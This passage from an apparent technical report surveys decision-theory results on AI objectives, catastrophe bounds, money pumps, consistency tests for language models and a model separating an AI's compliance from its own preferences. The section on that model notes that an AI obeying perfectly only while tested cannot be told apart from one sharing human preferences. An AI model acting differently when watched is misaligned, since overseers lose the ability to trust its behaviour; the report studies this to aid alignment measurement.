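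Their argument that p may still be tiny covers only the special case in which the environment is deterministic and an agent that can attain one outcome in a group can attain them all. Real groups often aren't like that. Most environments allow some sequence of camera images that ends in a clean kitchen, even though hardly any allow one exact sequence. If the agent can reach the easiest group nine times in ten, the bound in the example above falls from about 4 million bits to 4.4 bits. The theorem then no longer rules out a short and safe specification, though it doesn't provide one.

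Their estimate for the coding agent has a related problem. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. By their own analysis, however, only the information needed to pick out *a safe* outcome matters. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, that takes about 10 bits, however long each outcome's full description is. So the size of the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how well a few general features capture them, and nobody has measured either.

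The theorem also requires the proxy to stay fixed while the agent learns about its environment. It doesn't cover an agent that keeps learning what people want, as in an assistance game, and Marklund and colleagues recommend studying such agents. They add that companies usually train a system for a limited time and then freeze it, so it doesn't explicitly maximise anything when people use it. The abstract's claim that the results apply to any objective from "modern industrial AI development pipelines" is therefore true of the objectives but not necessarily of the systems trained on them.

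### How bad is catastrophic?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, offers reference points that don't rely on random behaviour. It starts from *baseline value*, V∅, the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than this without causing a catastrophe. The worst possible result is also an unsuitable reference point, because the worry is about an agent that does harm as a side effect, like people who clear a forest without meaning to hurt the animals in it.

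They therefore add *orthogonal value*, V⊥, the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is independent of the true reward and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

In one example, people have already moved a marker on a 48-by-48 grid close to where they want it, and they keep moving it closer. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the marker's good starting position and 3.7 from later improvements. Because orthogonal value is 0, an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has eliminated half the value people achieved or would have achieved, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

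The computer game Minecraft gives a better idea of the scale. Suppose a player with a phobia of spiders has spent years building a city in a world of a billion blocks. A very short program can fill such a world with random blocks, but a program that describes the city has to be much longer. The simplest distributions therefore contain neither the city nor buildings shaped like giant spiders, which the player would find worse than no city at all. So orthogonal value is far below baseline value but far above the worst case.

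Because the definition uses expected values, a small chance of losing everything counts the same as a certain small loss. On the grid, an agent that has a 1% chance of reducing the value to 0 and otherwise changes nothing is 0.01-catastrophic, just like one that is certain to undo 1% of the benefits. Designers who think no gain can make up for a risk of catastrophe would need a different measure.

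The paper also gives a reason to doubt a condition of the earlier theorem. Baseline value is high partly because people evolved on Earth and so want things that Earth has, such as oxygen. If human preferences developed to fit what was available, then what an agent can attain is some evidence about what is good.

### Will capable agents come to satisfy the axioms?

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises its objective. There is a well-known argument, which Bales traces to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that advanced AI will do this whatever its designers intend. If an agent violates the axioms, someone can use a money pump to trade it into a sure loss. Developers work hard to make their systems competent, and competent systems don't accept such trades. On this argument, advanced AI will therefore act as if it maximised expected utility.

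The first step has a gap, because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or smaller still. This may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, since the disaster might have happened without the payment.

Thornley objected in 2023 that the argument also fails for completeness, since an agent with incomplete preferences can escape the money pump by sticking to its earlier choices. Bales replies that Thornley is asking whether AI will really decide by maximising expected utility. He suspects that the argument works if we only want to model the AI's behaviour. The two positions may be compatible, because an agent that escapes this way may come to act as if its preferences were complete.

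Bales mainly objects that competent agents may not bother to make themselves immune to money pumps. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Some evidence also suggests that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because their preferences are simpler.

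Immunity to money pumps also has limited value. A money pump works only if someone knows about an inconsistency in the agent's preferences, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. That person can usually exploit the agent in other ways that the axioms don't protect against, such as false information or threats. Immunity also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. Maximising expected utility over a fully detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, though an agent may get close by using a rougher description.

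An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to pass on inconsistent preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A. Because the original AI prefers C to A, it would consider that swap a change for the worse.

The triviality argument also applies to money pumps. The fruit trader has paid three pennies for nothing only if an apple at the end is the same outcome as an apple at the start. If the trader enjoys swapping fruit, it paid for something it values. Anyone who uses money pumps to predict what an AI will do must first decide which differences between outcomes the AI cares about, and this again requires knowing its goals.

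Bales concludes that avoiding exploitation will push advanced AI towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations that come up often and where exploitation is likely. This is plausible, but we would have to test a particular system to learn how close it is to maximising expected utility.

### Scoring a model's consistency from its own answers

Andrews proposes a way to test language models without human judges or known correct answers. Each of three theorems gives an exact condition for a finite set of answers to be consistent, and a penalty measures how far the model's answers are from meeting that condition.

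The first is de Finetti's theorem on beliefs. The penalty is the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's stated probabilities. The robot in the first section gave 60% to the vase falling and 60% to its not falling. It was therefore sure to lose 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so its penalty is 0.1.

The second, Afriat's theorem, concerns purchases. Suppose an agent has $10. When tea costs $2 and coffee $1, it buys 4 teas and 2 coffees. When the prices are swapped, it buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so both choices can't fit a utility function in which more is better. The penalty is 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index, which is the fraction to which one has to shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. Here the index is 0.8 and the penalty 0.2. The index can miss a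 violation when a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the budget, but Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random removes this problem with probability 1.

The third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a sun ticket pays $1 if tomorrow is sunny, and a rain ticket pays $1 if it is rainy. With $3 to spend, an agent buys 4 sun tickets at 60 cents each and 2 rain tickets at 30 cents each. With $15 to spend and all tickets at 50 cents, it buys 10 sun tickets and 20 rain tickets. These purchases pass Afriat's test, because the agent couldn't have afforded the second basket the first time. But if the agent doesn't seek risk for its own sake, the first purchase implies that it considers sun at least twice as likely as rain, while the second implies that it considers rain at least as likely as sun.

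Andrews introduces a new penalty for this test, 1 − E, where E is the largest factor, up to 1, that can multiply the larger payoff in every comparison without producing a contradiction. In the ticket example, the agent always bought twice as many tickets of one kind as of the other, so E is 0.5. A model's penalty is 0 exactly when a single belief and a single utility function of the required kind fit all its choices.

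The August 2026 version of *Revealed Rationality* summarises other people's measurements and contains none of its own. In a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5's average cost efficiency was above 0.997 in all four areas tested, higher than people's in similar experiments. However, each task involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so there were few opportunities for the model's choices to conflict. Another study found that giving models a role, such as "economist", made their purchases substantially less consistent. Models' stated probabilities are less consistent than their purchases, and researchers have found many contradictions in the forecasts of models that reason at length. Nobody seems to have tried the third test on a language model.

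Andrews would also use the penalties in training, but in addition to other training signals, because a model that always spends its whole budget on tea passes Afriat's test perfectly.

Once a model is fairly consistent, one can try to infer its preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then fit the utilities that best explain the decisions. This lets them separate losses due to false beliefs from losses due to misaligned preferences. Suppose the kitchen robot's arm slips one time in ten, and the robot leaves the dishes alone. If it says that its arm slips three times in ten, its belief is wrong. If it gives the correct figure, it must value an untouched kitchen at 0.9 or more, on the scale where clean is 1 and broken is 0.

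The method works only if a model acts on the probabilities it states. Andrews cites Yamin and others, who found that models' stated beliefs did not fully explain their choices.

### Telling an AI's preferences from its principal's

When an AI chooses on someone's behalf, good choices may come from good preferences or from obedience. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, separates the two with what he calls the Luce Alignment Model. It builds on a rule by the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which a chooser picks each option with probability proportional to its utility. In the model, the AI follows the human's utilities u with probability α and its own utilities v otherwise. The probability that it picks x from a menu S is

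α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S)

where u(S) and v(S) are the sums over all options on the menu. Suleymanov calls α *compliance* and the similarity of u and v *alignment*.

The method relies on a property of Luce's rule. If a chooser has only one set of utilities, removing an option from the menu never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the others. If the AI mixes two sets of utilities, the ratios usually do change. The following numbers are from Suleymanov's example, with drinks as the options:

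| | Tea, coffee and juice on the menu | Only tea and coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Human picks | tea 1/2, coffee 1/3, juice 1/6 | tea 3/5, coffee 2/5 |
| AI picks | tea 1/3, coffee 1/3, juice 1/3 | tea 7/15, coffee 8/15 |

The human picks tea 1.5 times as often as coffee from both menus. The AI picks them equally often from the full menu, but without juice it picks coffee more often. To measure such shifts for any two choosers P and Q, write

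[P, Q] = P(tea, full) · Q(coffee, short) − P(coffee, full) · Q(tea, short)

where "full" and "short" are the two menus. For a single Luce chooser, [P, P] is 0. Let H be the human, A the AI acting only on its own utilities, and M the mixture that we observe. Multiplying out gives

- [M, M] = α(1 − α) · ([H, A] + [A, H])
- [M, H] + [H, M] = (1 − α) · ([H, A] + [A, H])

Dividing the first line by the second gives α. With the numbers in the table, this is 1/45 divided by 2/45, or ½. Subtracting the human's half from the AI's choices then gives the AI's own utilities for tea, coffee and juice, in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. The human's are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, so the AI's own ranking is the reverse.

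Suleymanov proves that if the model holds and the human and the AI choose differently, an experimenter who observes both can always recover compliance and both sets of utilities in this way, up to the choice of unit. If the AI chooses exactly as the human does, it may share the human's preferences or it may be obeying against its own, and the experimenter can't tell which from the data. This case matters most for safety, because a small drop in compliance can do a lot of harm if the AI's preferences are the opposite of the human's, while an AI that shares the human's preferences does no harm even if it stops obeying. The test also couldn't distinguish an AI that obeyed perfectly only while being tested from one that shares the human's preferences.

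If we observe only the AI, we also can't tell which utilities belong to the human, because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α gives the same choices. With at least four options, we can generally still recover the two sets of utilities and see how far apart they are, but not whose the AI usually follows.

Five axioms characterise the model when both choosers are observed. One of them requires every shift in the AI's choices to imply the same α, which makes the model testable. This test is useful because hidden preferences aren't the only possible cause of a shift. If the AI treats two brands of juice as nearly the same drink, removing one may change the other ratios even though the AI has only one set of preferences. Language models' choices also change with the order of the options. A single pair of menus can't distinguish these causes, so an experimenter needs many menus and has to shuffle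 the options.

### After the test

If a model passes all of these tests, some objective fits its answers, and the theorems in this report apply to that objective whether it is good or bad. If the model is also very capable, consistency may make a mistake in the objective more dangerous, because the model will pursue the mistaken objective without making choices that work against each other.

If the model violates the axioms, as GPT-5.4 often did in the study by Ajayi and colleagues, no single utility function fits its choices. We therefore can't use a representation theorem to infer the form of its objective, and Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that it will accept free information. The catastrophe theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes an agent that maximises its proxy exactly. Inconsistent choices don't make the model safe, though, because an agent that loosens the grid's safety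 limits on Monday may cause a blackout before it comes to prefer tighter limits on Tuesday.

Most systems will probably be consistent about some things and not others. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one fixed role for each set of questions and looking for an underlying objective only where its answers have passed the consistency tests.
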